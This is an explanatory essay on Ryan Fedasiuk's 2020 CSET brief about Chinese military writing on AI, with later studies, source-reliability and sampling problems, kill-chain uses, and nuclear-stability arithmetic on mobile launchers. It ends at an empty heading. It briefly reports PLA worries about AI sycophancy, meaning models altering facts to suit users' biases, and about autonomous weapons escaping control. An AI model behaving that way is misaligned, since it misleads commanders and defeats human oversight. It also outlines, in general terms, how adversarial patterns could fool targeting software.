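# Ryan Fedasiuk's 2020 survey of Chinese military writing on AI and future warfare

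## What the brief read, and how far such sources can be trusted

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* is a policy brief by Ryan Fedasiuk, published in August 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Fedasiuk read 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 on artificial intelligence (AI) and future weapons. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), defence industry engineers and academics at leading universities wrote the articles. He wanted to know how they expected AI to change what armed forces can do and how they thought it would affect strategic stability, meaning that rival powers have little incentive to use force first, above all nuclear force.

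Fedasiuk found that the Chinese military writers he surveyed expected AI to make forces better at detecting, targeting and striking the enemy, and that they worried about strategic stability. They tended to credit the United States with more military AI than open reporting supported, and they described shortages of data, computing power and technical skill on the Chinese side.

Fedasiuk was a research analyst at CSET at the time. His work there included military applications of AI, the American security posture in East Asia, and Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology, according to CSET's page *Ryan Fedasiuk*. From 2022 to 2024 he advised the State Department on relations with China and was the US government's main point of contact with the Chinese embassy. He is now a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and teaches open-source intelligence methods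 at Georgetown, according to the Federalist Society's profile, *Ryan Fedasiuk*.

### Three stages of modernization

Chinese doctrine divides PLA modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization (机械化) brings in advanced machinery, vehicles and equipment. Informatization (信息化) adds information systems, networks and data to every part of operations, including command and control (the people, procedures and networks through which commanders direct forces). Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI and related technology into the forces. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and to speed up intelligentization. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that the definitions remained purposefully vague. An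 author who writes of "intelligentized weapons" may therefore mean a drone with better image recognition or a missile that picks its own target. Yuan, in *China and AI-Military Integration* (May 2026), describes a force still moving from network-centric warfare towards AI and automation.

### The case for reading journals

Most English-language work on the subject had concentrated on statements by high-ranking officers and on official plans. Fedasiuk thought this focus was right but insufficient, because high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice, and sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", which speakers can engage in without consequence and which may therefore reveal little about their real intentions. He proposed also reading what was written by the people who develop and deploy the technology day to day.

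In support he cites *Deciphering China's Intentions*, a July 2019 article in The Asan Forum by Joel Wuthnow, a specialist on the Chinese military. Wuthnow shows how little information an official text can contain. Xi's 2017 report to the Party Congress set the goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century. That could mean a military with the most modern equipment, one able to beat the United States in a regional war, or one that operates around the globe, and Wuthnow doubts that even senior officials have decided which. Official documents also serve other purposes. By writing "Xi Jinping Thought" into its constitution, the Party showed Xi's standing, regardless of what the Thought contained.

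Wuthnow is almost as critical of the kind of source Fedasiuk chose, writings by Chinese experts. These are plentiful and easy to get through online databases, but it is unclear how closely they resemble thinking inside the Communist Party. Foreign readers also struggle to tell well-informed experts from those who merely publish a lot. Wuthnow's article therefore supports Fedasiuk's doubts about official plans better than it supports using expert writings instead.

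An engineer who predicts in a journal that drone swarms will transform war also faces no penalty if they do not. But Sam Bresnick, who carried out a similar study for CSET four years later, argues that these authors write in Chinese for other Chinese defence specialists and have little reason to misrepresent the technology to them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had reached a similar view in 2015 after reviewing more than 300 articles on the PLA's shortcomings. In *China's Incomplete Military Transformation*, they judged it extremely unlikely that the PLA could use so large a literature mainly to deceive foreigners, because it would mislead its own officers, who make up most of the readership. They did suspect some everyday exaggeration, since a writer may overstate a problem to break a deadlock over reform.

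Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) had already drawn on academic articles, along with Chinese media and official plans. Fedasiuk confined himself to one defined set of articles and built a framework for assessing their arguments by what each implied for military capabilities and strategic stability. Such a framework lets readers see which arguments recur, whereas a looser study might feature only the most striking quotation.

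Fedasiuk calls all the writers he surveys "experts", though their positions differ widely. An officer may know how units handle their equipment but has a career to protect. An engineer knows the technology but may want funding for it. A university academic may have seen neither the equipment nor the plans. A sentence that begins "Chinese experts believe" describes the views of this mixed group, and readers can't tell from it whether anyone in command agrees.

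### Secrecy, access and censorship

In August 2020 the American outlet The Dispatch recommended the brief in its newsletter *The Kitchen Sync*, although it wrote that Fedasiuk had read 58 journals, when he had read 58 articles. It thought the method was helpful for "cutting through the bluster of official statements and speeches", but objected that unclassified articles will not describe "Assassin's Mace" weapons, which a military holds in reserve until war begins to surprise the enemy. The Dispatch was certain that both countries were developing such weapons.

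The objection is decisive against any estimate of what China possesses, but less damaging to a study of beliefs, such as Fedasiuk's. It still matters because an officer who knows of a secret programme may think differently about AI from a colleague who does not, and the colleague is freer to publish. Secrecy can also hide weakness. Wuthnow points out that the PLA may be concealing vulnerabilities in critical systems, and RAND assumed that unclassified publications omit the most sensitive weaknesses. A gap in the journals could therefore make the PLA look weaker or stronger than it is.

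Bresnick adds that even honest authors are limited as sources. Many have no tie to the PLA, and those who do may not know about its latest advances or may not be allowed to discuss them. He therefore makes no claim about how much influence the authors he read, or their views, have within the Chinese defence establishment.

Censorship is harder to assess because suppressed articles leave no trace. Bresnick warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications, more so as the political system tightens. He partly answers this concern in a Lawfare podcast, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), where he says that specialist journals appear to be less censored than the mass media because academics use them to talk to one another. But RAND researchers found the same criticisms so regularly in military newspapers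 and journals that they suspected preapproved talking points. If that happens in writing on AI, ten articles that make the same complaint may reflect a single, officially backed opinion.

### How search terms shape what a researcher finds

Bresnick's study shows in detail how a researcher assembles such a collection. He used a snapshot, taken on 30 March 2023, of China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of Chinese journals, conference papers and theses. He searched titles and abstracts from January 2020 to December 2022 for pairs of keywords and found about 250 papers. He read their titles and abstracts, kept the 130 relevant to military AI, and read those in full. He then concentrated on 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding the technology.

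The 59 papers came from the same kinds of author as Fedasiuk's articles. PLA affiliates wrote 20, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 listed no affiliation, came from a company without clear defence links, or were by a ministry-affiliated researcher. So only about a third were certainly written by people attached to the armed forces, although more than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

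Fedasiuk's appendix lists seven pairs of keywords. Six pair "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and the seventh pairs "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". A paper on AI for supply or staff planning would turn up only if its title or abstract also mentioned weapons or deterrence. The list does not include "intelligentization", the PLA's word for the subject.

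Such a search favours articles about stability, which may help explain why Bresnick reports that most of the scholars he cites think emerging technologies could harm it. The strength of this bias is unclear, because "weapon" is a common word and the pair of terms containing it may have returned more papers than the other six pairs together. Most of the papers he cites also deal with the current state of AI-enabled capabilities, so the bias affects his findings about technical obstacles less.

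The appendix also lists the Chinese word for "deterrence" (威慑) beside "nuclear weapons", which may be a printing error. If Bresnick did run the search that way, he probably missed few papers, because the Chinese for nuclear weapons (核武器) contains the word for weapon (武器), and his "weapon" search should have found most papers that mentioned nuclear weapons. It could have missed those that mentioned machine learning but not artificial intelligence.

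A calculation shows why selection matters so much in a collection of this size. The figures are an illustration and come from none of these studies. Suppose that 29 of 58 articles, or 50%, predict that AI will make war more likely. If the 58 were a random sample from a large literature, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 58) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 37% and 63%.

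However, these articles are not a random sample. Suppose that one article in five in the literature is about stability, and that 80% of those are pessimistic, compared with 30% of the rest. The true share of pessimistic articles is then 40%. If a search over-represents articles about stability, so that they make up half of its results, the share will appear to be 55%. That 15-point bias is larger than the margin of error. Using 5,800 articles instead of 58 would reduce the margin to little more than one point but would not reduce the bias.

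Fedasiuk's summary contains claims of this type, such as what Chinese experts "most often argued". They are sound descriptions of the 58 articles but weak estimates of opinion across the PLA. Repeated official talking points would make the estimates even weaker, because the formula for the margin of error assumes that each article is an independent observation.

A search also depends on what the database lets foreign users see. Victor (2024) reports in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that subscribers outside China found their access to CNKI blocked or limited in 2023. Some access returned in 2024, but some journals on national security stayed closed. In a later study of this kind for RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with PLA ties. Where their results differ from Fedasiuk's, the choice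 of journals and the years between the two studies may explain part of the difference.

### When a recommendation counts as an admission

Some authors whom Bresnick read named no shortcoming in the PLA and only recommended what China should develop. He treated their recommendations as evidence of where they believe the PLA needs to make progress, because open criticism of the PLA can have professional consequences and a careful author will phrase a complaint as advice.

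Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army officer and former attaché in Beijing, gives reason to doubt that premise. The PLA regularly criticizes itself in public. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Blasko lists five stock slogans about the force's failings and counts 557 appearances of them since 2006 in articles in the *PLA Daily*, its official newspaper. (Some articles may be counted twice, because two of the slogans often appear together.) The "Five Incapables" of 2015, for example, holds that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Units must study such texts in political training, and the purpose is to make them work harder.

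The two accounts can both be right. The slogans carry the authority of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so an officer who repeats one runs little risk. An engineer who criticises a particular missile programme lacks that protection, so Bresnick's reading of advice as veiled criticism is plausible in that case.

Inferring a weakness from a recommendation can still mislead. An author who calls for algorithms that learn from small samples may think the PLA lacks combat data, or may be describing the next step in the field or making a case for the laboratory's budget. Every military also has too little combat data. Bresnick reduces the danger by identifying whether a concern is specific to China. A recommendation alone is much weaker evidence of a failing than of a priority. The inference is safest where other authors state the same shortage directly, as several do for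 combat data.

The rule also affects how common doubt appears to be. Bresnick chose the 59 papers because they discuss barriers, so they cannot show how many Chinese authors see any. The 130 relevant papers are a better base. The 59 make up 45% of them, but that figure depends partly on how readily one counts advice as discussion of a barrier.

### Checking words against purchases

In 2015, RAND addressed these difficulties by comparing what PLA authors wrote with outside assessments, including reports by the American, Taiwanese and Japanese governments. The researchers tried to leave out assessments based on the same Chinese publications, since these would have repeated the publications' claims without confirming them. They found substantial overlap, for instance on the PLA's difficulty in getting its services to fight together. Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses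 for Achieving the PRC's Goals* (2025), recommend comparing the writing with what the PLA does and what it could do but refrains from doing.

For AI, the most useful conduct to examine is buying. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk and his colleagues at CSET examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on the PLA's purchasing requests. This method misses secret purchases, just as reading journals misses secret programmes, and a contract does not prove that the equipment works. But a contract is more credible evidence than an article because the buyer has to pay for what it orders.

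## What Chinese authors expected AI to do in battle and in command

According to CSET's summary, the Chinese experts in Fedasiuk's brief expected gains in detection, targeting and strikes to come mainly from intelligent munitions, drones, and software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

Chinese writers also thought that machine learning would reduce what a state risks losing when it signals or uses force. A state signals when it makes a military move to show resolve, such as sending an aircraft close to a disputed island. Shooting down a crewed aircraft may kill the pilot, but shooting down a drone destroys only a machine, so a state can send drones more often and into more dangerous places. The same reasoning applies in combat. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, cite a writer in the Party newspaper *Study Times* who imagined thousands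 of cheap drones attacking together to exhaust an expensive air defence system.

### One strike from sensor to target

Military writers call the steps between finding a target and hitting it the "kill chain" (杀伤链). *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), sorts recent PLA research by these steps. Its categories let readers follow an imaginary strike on a warship several hundred kilometres from the Chinese coast.

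The first task is to search the images and signals from satellites, drones and radars, which collect far more than analysts can look through. Detection software scans everything and flags the few images or signals that may show a ship, which saves time and makes tired analysts less likely to overlook one. PLA researchers are also working on software that tells operators when an enemy is jamming their radar.

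The force then has to identify what it has found. Software compares the object's shape, movement and radar emissions with known examples and labels it a destroyer, a tanker or a decoy, which saves missiles if the label is correct. Four researchers at the PLA Air Force Engineering University have also tried to predict the purpose of an enemy's unmanned craft, so that defenders neither waste weapons on a decoy nor ignore an attack drone.

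Tracking matters because the ship keeps moving. At 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour, it can travel 9.3 kilometres in ten minutes. If ten minutes pass between the last sighting and the missile's arrival, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of

π × 9.3² ≈ 270 square kilometres.

If software cuts the delay to two minutes, the ship can travel only about 1.9 kilometres, and the circle shrinks to about 11 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a fifth cuts the area to a twenty-fifth. A missile's flight alone may take longer than two minutes, so fresh tracking data during the flight are also valuable.

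In January 2025 Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, wrote in *PLA Daily* about a system for choosing weapons that resembles a taxi company's dispatch software. The system issues a list of targets as they appear, estimates the damage each available weapon would do, and assigns the task, so planners do not decide beforehand which unit will fire. A suitable launcher on land, at sea or in the air can then fire.

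During the missile's final approach, guidance software distinguishes the ship from waves and other vessels and steers the missile towards it. An intelligent munition can therefore hit even if the target coordinates it was originally given are slightly out of date.

Wang and colleagues think AI suits the early steps better than the later ones. Existing systems are good at identifying and classifying objects, but a decision to fire may require a robust "world model", meaning a representation of physics, cause and effect, and risk. They judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked one. In PLA publications, they found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the whole sequence, and no evidence of concrete applications. Work on drone swarms has reached physical tests. In January 2026, after the period of their review, Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more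 than 200 drones with software from the National University of Defense Technology.

Fedasiuk's finding that PLA research concentrates on kill chains calls for some caution, because the 16 journals he chose include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Modern Defense Technology*, which naturally publish more about missiles than about logistics.

### How an enemy could break the strike

The experts in the brief worried that reliance on AI would leave systems vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err. Classification software learns statistical patterns from its training images, including some that a person would never notice. A warship's crew could exploit this without breaking into a computer, by painting a pattern on the deck or altering the ship's radar reflection so that the software labels it a cargo ship.

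The software does not crash or give a warning, but the dispatch system never lists the ship, so no missile is launched. The same method can also draw missiles to a barge by making the software misidentify it as a destroyer. The method is harder to use at sea than in a laboratory because the pattern has to work from many angles, in poor weather and against several kinds of sensor at once.

The experts also worried that cyber vulnerabilities could threaten command and control. An intruder in the network could delay the target list by ten minutes, by which time the ship may have moved nine kilometres. The intruder could also change the coordinates or block the order to fire. Such an attack can ruin the strike even if the software has identified the ship correctly.

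Later PLA authors have added to the list. Wang and colleagues cite research on backdoors in AI systems and on malicious code, as well as two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University who fear attacks on computing centres and power plants. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also report complaints that AI solves problems within a specific range and copes badly with new situations. A captain might escape without any technical trick by manoeuvring in a way that no ship in the training data did.

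The fear of attacks on command networks is understandable, because the PLA plans to make such attacks itself. Kania's *Command Confrontation* (2025) reports that the PLA's leading theorists expect command and surveillance systems to be the primary targets in a war. They want to paralyse the enemy's systems while keeping their own running, and the PLA has built an extensive underground network of fibre-optic cables. Buried cables are hard to jam or destroy, but they don't prevent someone from sending a falsified target list over them.

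### How much machines should decide

PLA writers disagree most about who or what should decide to fire. Pollpeter and Kerrigan of CNA, an American research institute, studied this question in 52 articles published between 18 October 2017, when Xi called for faster intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. The period overlaps with Fedasiuk's, but the sources differ. The 52 articles came from six media outlets, 69% of them from *PLA Daily*, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that such articles often treat technical questions briefly.

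Cooperation between people and machines came up in 34 of the 52 articles. Most writers wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level. They reasoned that people must design and manage the machines, that war is a conflict between people, and that software cannot match a commander's creativity. One added that people are better at finding the weak point of an enemy's intelligent weapons.

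A minority expected machines to eventually replace people, because war would become too fast and complicated for the human brain. One of them pointed to the 2016 match in which Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

The writers agreed less about how much to leave to individual weapons, even when they could all say they favoured human command. One wanted commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders personally, and thought that giving machines total autonomy would be a disaster for humanity. Two others would have people choose the targets and assign the mission, then leave the reconnaissance, the strike and the damage assessment to the weapon.

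Military writers often describe such differences by a person's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, an officer must approve the missile launch. With a human on the loop, the system launches unless an officer stops it. With the human out of the loop, it launches without anyone's approval or supervision. Large swarms make the second arrangement more likely, because an operator can approve a swarm's mission but hardly every shot. If the operator of 200 drones took ten seconds to approve one action by each, one round of approvals would take more than half an hour.

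Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare and would apparently need one before it could write doctrine.

In his chapter on Chinese defence AI, John Lee cites Fedasiuk's brief when he writes that people in China, as elsewhere, are grappling with the gap between current capabilities and the implications of full machine autonomy. He adds that the PLA keeps deploying more capable semi-autonomous craft while its doctrine and organization are still evolving. Lee thus treats the brief as evidence that the discussion is unsettled, a claim that 58 articles can support well. He expects any move to take people out of the loop to stay at the lower levels of command.

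### Whether PLA writers overrate AI

Some American experts believe that Chinese theorists overestimate AI and overlook its vulnerabilities. To examine this claim, Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Takagi (2025) reports in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that 132 of them dealt with military AI. Of these, 40 discussed its use in decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence people's minds, and 10 situational awareness on the battlefield.

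He concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits. The writers warned that unmanned weapons could escape control, that enemy deception would contaminate the data, and that language models such as ChatGPT give random answers to military questions outside their training. (Takagi also writes that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization. CNA's study starts on the day Xi called for it there, so this is a mistake, though it does not affect his counts.)

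Some Chinese writers whose articles Takagi describes seem to expect too much of AI, even though they know its flaws. They foresee three phases. AI first helps commanders, for example by finding similar wars in history, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions from planning through to combat. To show that the last phase is likely, they cite AI's high scores in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad, and infer that it could surpass most commanders. But exams have set answers and no enemy, so high scores may not show that AI can command in war.

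Chinese authors also point to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, as a sign that AI could predict wars without learning from human experience. Unlike war, Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. These comparisons gave little reason to believe the forecast, though it may yet come true, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

Takagi attributes the optimism to a belief that AI will bring new forms of warfare, and that a first-class army designs wars while a second-class army responds to them. On this view, AI's present defects matter less, much as horse manure on London's streets stopped being a problem once cars arrived. One could use this argument to dismiss almost any defect, and it gives no way to tell which ones will disappear.

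In PLA writing from 2024 and 2025, Wang and his colleagues at RAND again found concern about technical weaknesses. Some writers feared that AI would produce false information, or would trap commanders in "information cocoons" where they stop looking at other sources. But the RAND researchers found little about uncontrolled AI, whereas Takagi lists weapons slipping out of control among the dangers described in the articles he read. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of sources, since Takagi read essays on military theory and the RAND researchers read a good deal of engineering research. A drone that stops obeying its operator is also a narrower problem than an AI system that pursues its own aims. The RAND researchers add that the PLA may confine sensitive topics to classified journals.

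The warnings continued in 2026. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily* called for action against AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. In November, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a contributor's article in *PLA Daily* about uncertainty in command, argued that AI had embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the chain rather than removing it.

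PLA writers do discuss AI's weaknesses, at least in what they publish. Sycophancy is a particular problem for those who rely on human command as the safeguard. If a commander already believes that a ship is a destroyer, and the software is biased toward confirming what he believes, his approval adds no real check.

### The promise that AI will not replace commanders

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the full texts of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. Lim found 45 articles from 2018 that stated outright that a human commander has the last word when forces use AI, and 153 from 2025.

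Much of that rise reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, which went from 967 to 2,513 articles over the same years. The share of those articles containing the promise rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled, growing nearly as fast as the number containing the promise. The figures show that *PLA Daily* has kept repeating the promise as it publishes more about AI, but they are weaker evidence that the newspaper has become more insistent about it.

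Lim cautions that such counts show an institution's commitment, not what officers privately believe, because *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorization. The promise is also safe to make, since Marxist and Maoist teaching holds that people decide wars. The same newspaper also printed Gao and Chen's account of a system that assigns strikes and completes the kill chain "autonomously". The account doesn't make clear where the commander would step in.

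Lim's larger argument is that the purges of senior officers show Xi distrusts his commanders, and that the turn to AI expresses a hope that machines can make up for them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. That left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Zhang and Liu were the last men at the top with substantial operational experience.

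Nouwens (2025) had already raised a similar possibility in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. She wrote that if corruption persists in the high ranks, leaders could seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers.

The published articles offer little support for the idea, though it is plausible. The purges removed men at the strategic level, where PLA writers most want people to make the decisions. None of the 52 articles in CNA's study proposed AI as a remedy for poor officers, and Wang and colleagues list it only as a use to watch for. A leader who distrusts his generals may also distrust software he cannot inspect, and Nouwens reports that PLA researchers see political risk as an obstacle to AI-enabled command.

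### Doctrine, exercises and fielded systems

Further essays are unlikely to settle how much the PLA will let machines decide. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, describes two recent articles in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian wants AI to automate decisions in real time. In the other, a group of military scholars wants algorithms to help commanders process information and make plans. The proposals may conflict, or Zhu may mean only tasks for which people are too slow, such as shooting down incoming missiles.

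Doctrine could settle this by specifying both what AI is for and which decisions a machine may make, at which level of command and under what conditions. Kania describes a PLA that centralizes command at the top but wants commanders in the field to use their initiative. AI could serve either aim by helping a distant headquarters direct every launcher or helping a local officer keep fighting after losing contact.

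Exercises would show whether units follow the doctrine. The most revealing exercises would have the opposing side jam the network or plant false targets, since observers could see whether officers overrule the software and whether the weapons wait for orders when the link fails. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking exercises, field tests and deployments to learn how often ideas from the journals reach the forces.

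Evidence from fielded systems is the hardest to obtain. The September 2025 parade in Beijing displayed unmanned forces, but observers can't tell from seeing a drone on a truck whether it needs permission to fire. Nouwens believes that open sources cannot be used to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI. She suggests watching civilian Chinese decision-making software instead. That would indicate what the PLA could build, but not how much authority its commanders would hand over to AI.

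## Fears of escalation and of losing the ability to retaliate

The Chinese experts in Fedasiuk's brief thought that AI would undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. According to CSET's summary, they most often argued that AI could make miscalculation or escalation more likely, and could make a country less likely to have enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to retaliate. They worried in particular that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose Chinese command and control systems, and leave China less time to respond to an imminent attack.

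A state can wait in a crisis if it is sure it can strike back after the worst possible attack. Without that certainty, it has a reason to fire early, and a rival who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier.

### Miscalculation at machine speed

In the argument about miscalculation, AI speeds up operations, so commanders hand more decisions to software to keep up. That software sometimes behaves in ways its operators cannot explain. The other side sees only the result, such as a drone opening fire near a disputed island, and has to guess whether anyone ordered it. If it assumes the attack was ordered and responds with fast systems of its own, the fighting may spread before either leadership understands how it began.

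*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024), a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, reports all of these concerns. Writers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued that large-scale military use of AI would make crises more uncertain and harder to control. Others feared that competing states would field systems before testing them properly, or that unexpected AI behaviour would make nuclear command systems less reliable and lead to an accidental nuclear conflict. In almost every paper Bresnick read on escalation, the writers expected AI to make it harder to control.

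The weakest step in the argument is the inference that fast weapons will force leaders to make hurried decisions. Two drones can exchange fire within a second, but a president does not have to respond within the hour unless he would lose irreplaceable forces by waiting. Speed is therefore most dangerous when forces are also vulnerable. Losing drones instead of pilots might make some incidents less tense, but if states send drones more readily, there will probably be more incidents.

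### Air defences, command networks and warning time

An air defence system has a limited number of interceptors and can track only so many targets at once. Weapons that coordinate their arrival can exceed both limits. The Chinese writers Fedasiuk surveyed had an American anti-ship missile in mind, so this is mainly a problem of conventional war. It becomes a nuclear problem if the defences also protect missile bases, radars or command posts.

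A *PLA Daily* article of July 2021 argued that drone swarms could get through layered defences and destroy the forces China would retaliate with, leaving the attacker with "unilaterally assured destruction". Alex Lewis Richter describes the article in a 2025 study for Jamestown, a research foundation in Washington. He also cites Chinese experts who disagree, because drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Their objection is a good one for silos, but radars are much easier to destroy, and China needs them to detect an attack.

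The fear for command and control is that software could automatically find and exploit flaws in the computer networks that nuclear forces depend on. Any large network probably has undiscovered flaws. For the fear to be justified, attackers would also have to find them faster than defenders can repair them, which is far from certain because defenders can run the same software on their own systems. Some of the analysts in the Jamestown study expect a continuing race between attackers and defenders.

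Even an unsuccessful intrusion could be dangerous. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology point out that a government has little time to detect such an attack and work out who is responsible. If its nuclear systems begin to fail during a crisis, it may feel pressure to use its weapons while it can. Chinese proposals to reduce the danger include adding backup networks and making critical infrastructure harder for an enemy to map.

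Some networks and sensors serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a problem specialists call entanglement. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack a network to stop conventional missiles, and Chinese leaders might mistake this for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* (Carnegie, 2018) warned that such links make nuclear use through miscalculation or accident more likely. The warning did not depend on AI, but AI would make it more urgent by making such attacks easier.

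The experts also named American decision support and training software, presumably because a staff that plans faster can attack with less visible preparation. A state that expects little warning may adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Although China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, the US Department of Defense assesses that China is building sensors that would allow it to launch on warning, according to Jamestown. Launch on warning saves missiles from destruction on the ground, but a sensor error could start a nuclear war.

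### Hunting mobile launchers

Fedasiuk says American leaders should think twice about systems such as one that autonomously tracks China's road-mobile launchers. These large trucks carry a ballistic missile, raise it upright and fire it, and they survive by moving and hiding. Yuan finds the same concern in later Chinese writing, where authors fear that AI could help an enemy find, follow and destroy concealed launchers.

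Suppose, using made-up numbers, that China has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average, 10 survive. If better tracking raises that chance to 98%, only 2 survive. An improvement of eight percentage points for the attacker therefore reduces the number of launchers China has left to retaliate with by four-fifths.

The chance that no launcher survives also rises. If the outcomes are independent, so that the loss of one launcher makes the loss of another neither more nor less likely, it goes from

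0.90¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

to

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or from about 1 in 38,000 to about 13%. Even then, the attacker has an 87% chance of facing at least one surviving missile, which may be enough to deter it. Chinese planners would still have reason to worry. To have 10 survivors on average again, they would need 500 launchers instead of 100.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.98. To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find it, track it until the weapon arrives, and hit it. If the three steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 99.3% of the time to reach 0.98, and the attacker must carry them out against every launcher in the country at nearly the same moment.

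Moving launchers are harder to destroy. If a fifth of the launchers drive out of reach before the warheads land, the probability of destroying each one falls to 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.78, and about 22 survive. According to FAS's *Geolocating China's Unprecedented Missile Launch*, China's newer DF-31AG launcher manoeuvres better than its predecessor and probably needs less support. For similar reasons, some Chinese experts doubt that drones could hunt down launchers hidden in mountain caves and other remote places.

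Decoys save launchers only if the attacker cannot strike every target and its AI has not learned to recognise the decoys. Suppose that China has 100 real launchers and adds 100 decoys that the attacker's software cannot distinguish from them. If the attacker can strike only 100 targets, on average it aims at 50 real launchers and destroys 49, so 51 survive. If it can strike all 200, only 2 survive, though the attack costs twice as much.

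The assumption that strikes succeed or fail independently matters just as much. The same software might guide every strike, so one flaw, or one camouflage pattern that deceives it, would affect them all. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that the software works and all 100 launchers are destroyed, and a 2% chance that it fails and all 100 survive to retaliate. The average number of survivors is still 2, but the chance that none survives rises from 13% to 98%. Neither side can therefore judge its safety from the average alone.

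Surviving launchers must also receive the order to fire, and their missiles must get past missile defences. If only half of the launchers receive the order and half of their missiles get through, 10 surviving launchers deliver 2.5 missiles on average and 2 deliver half a missile. The fears about command networks and mobile launchers therefore reinforce each other. However, China also has missiles in silos and on submarines, so losing its mobile launchers would not disarm it.

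### How AI could steady deterrence

The best argument that AI could be stabilizing is that it could improve early warning. Chinese experts in the Jamestown study note that commanders may receive more information about an enemy's actions than they can absorb. Software could screen this information for false warnings, giving leaders more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and none is an attack. Analysts who misjudge one signal in 1,000 would raise a false alarm about once a year, compared with about once every 50 years for software that misjudges one in 50,000.

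Software that warns of nuclear attack has few examples to learn from because such attacks are rare, and one Chinese observer expects the shortage of good data to produce unreliable results. An enemy could also tamper with the data or circulate a faked video of a leader giving orders. Whether AI makes a crisis more stable depends partly on how leaders use it. It can make waiting easier by helping them dismiss false alarms, but its errors become more dangerous if they trust it enough to launch on its warning.

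An AI tool that reassures its owner can also threaten a rival. Su and Yuan (2023) propose using AI both to identify nuclear attacks faster and to predict where an enemy may deploy its nuclear weapons, according to *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, an annotated bibliography of Chinese texts. Other Chinese analysts discuss sending large numbers of cheap underwater drones to follow American missile submarines. Sceptics answer that no navy could deploy enough drones to cover so much sea. If the idea did work, American leaders would have the same fear about their submarines that Chinese authors have about mobile launchers.

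Yuan reports that Chinese experts recognise the risks but are generally confident that overall strategic stability can be maintained. They see current uses of AI in nuclear forces as tentative, and they expect nuclear powers to protect their weapons through hardening, concealment and spare systems. This judgement is milder than the brief's. The two are compatible if AI weakens stability without destroying it, but someone who reads only the brief's summary could miss how confident Chinese experts remain.

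### How far later readings confirm the finding

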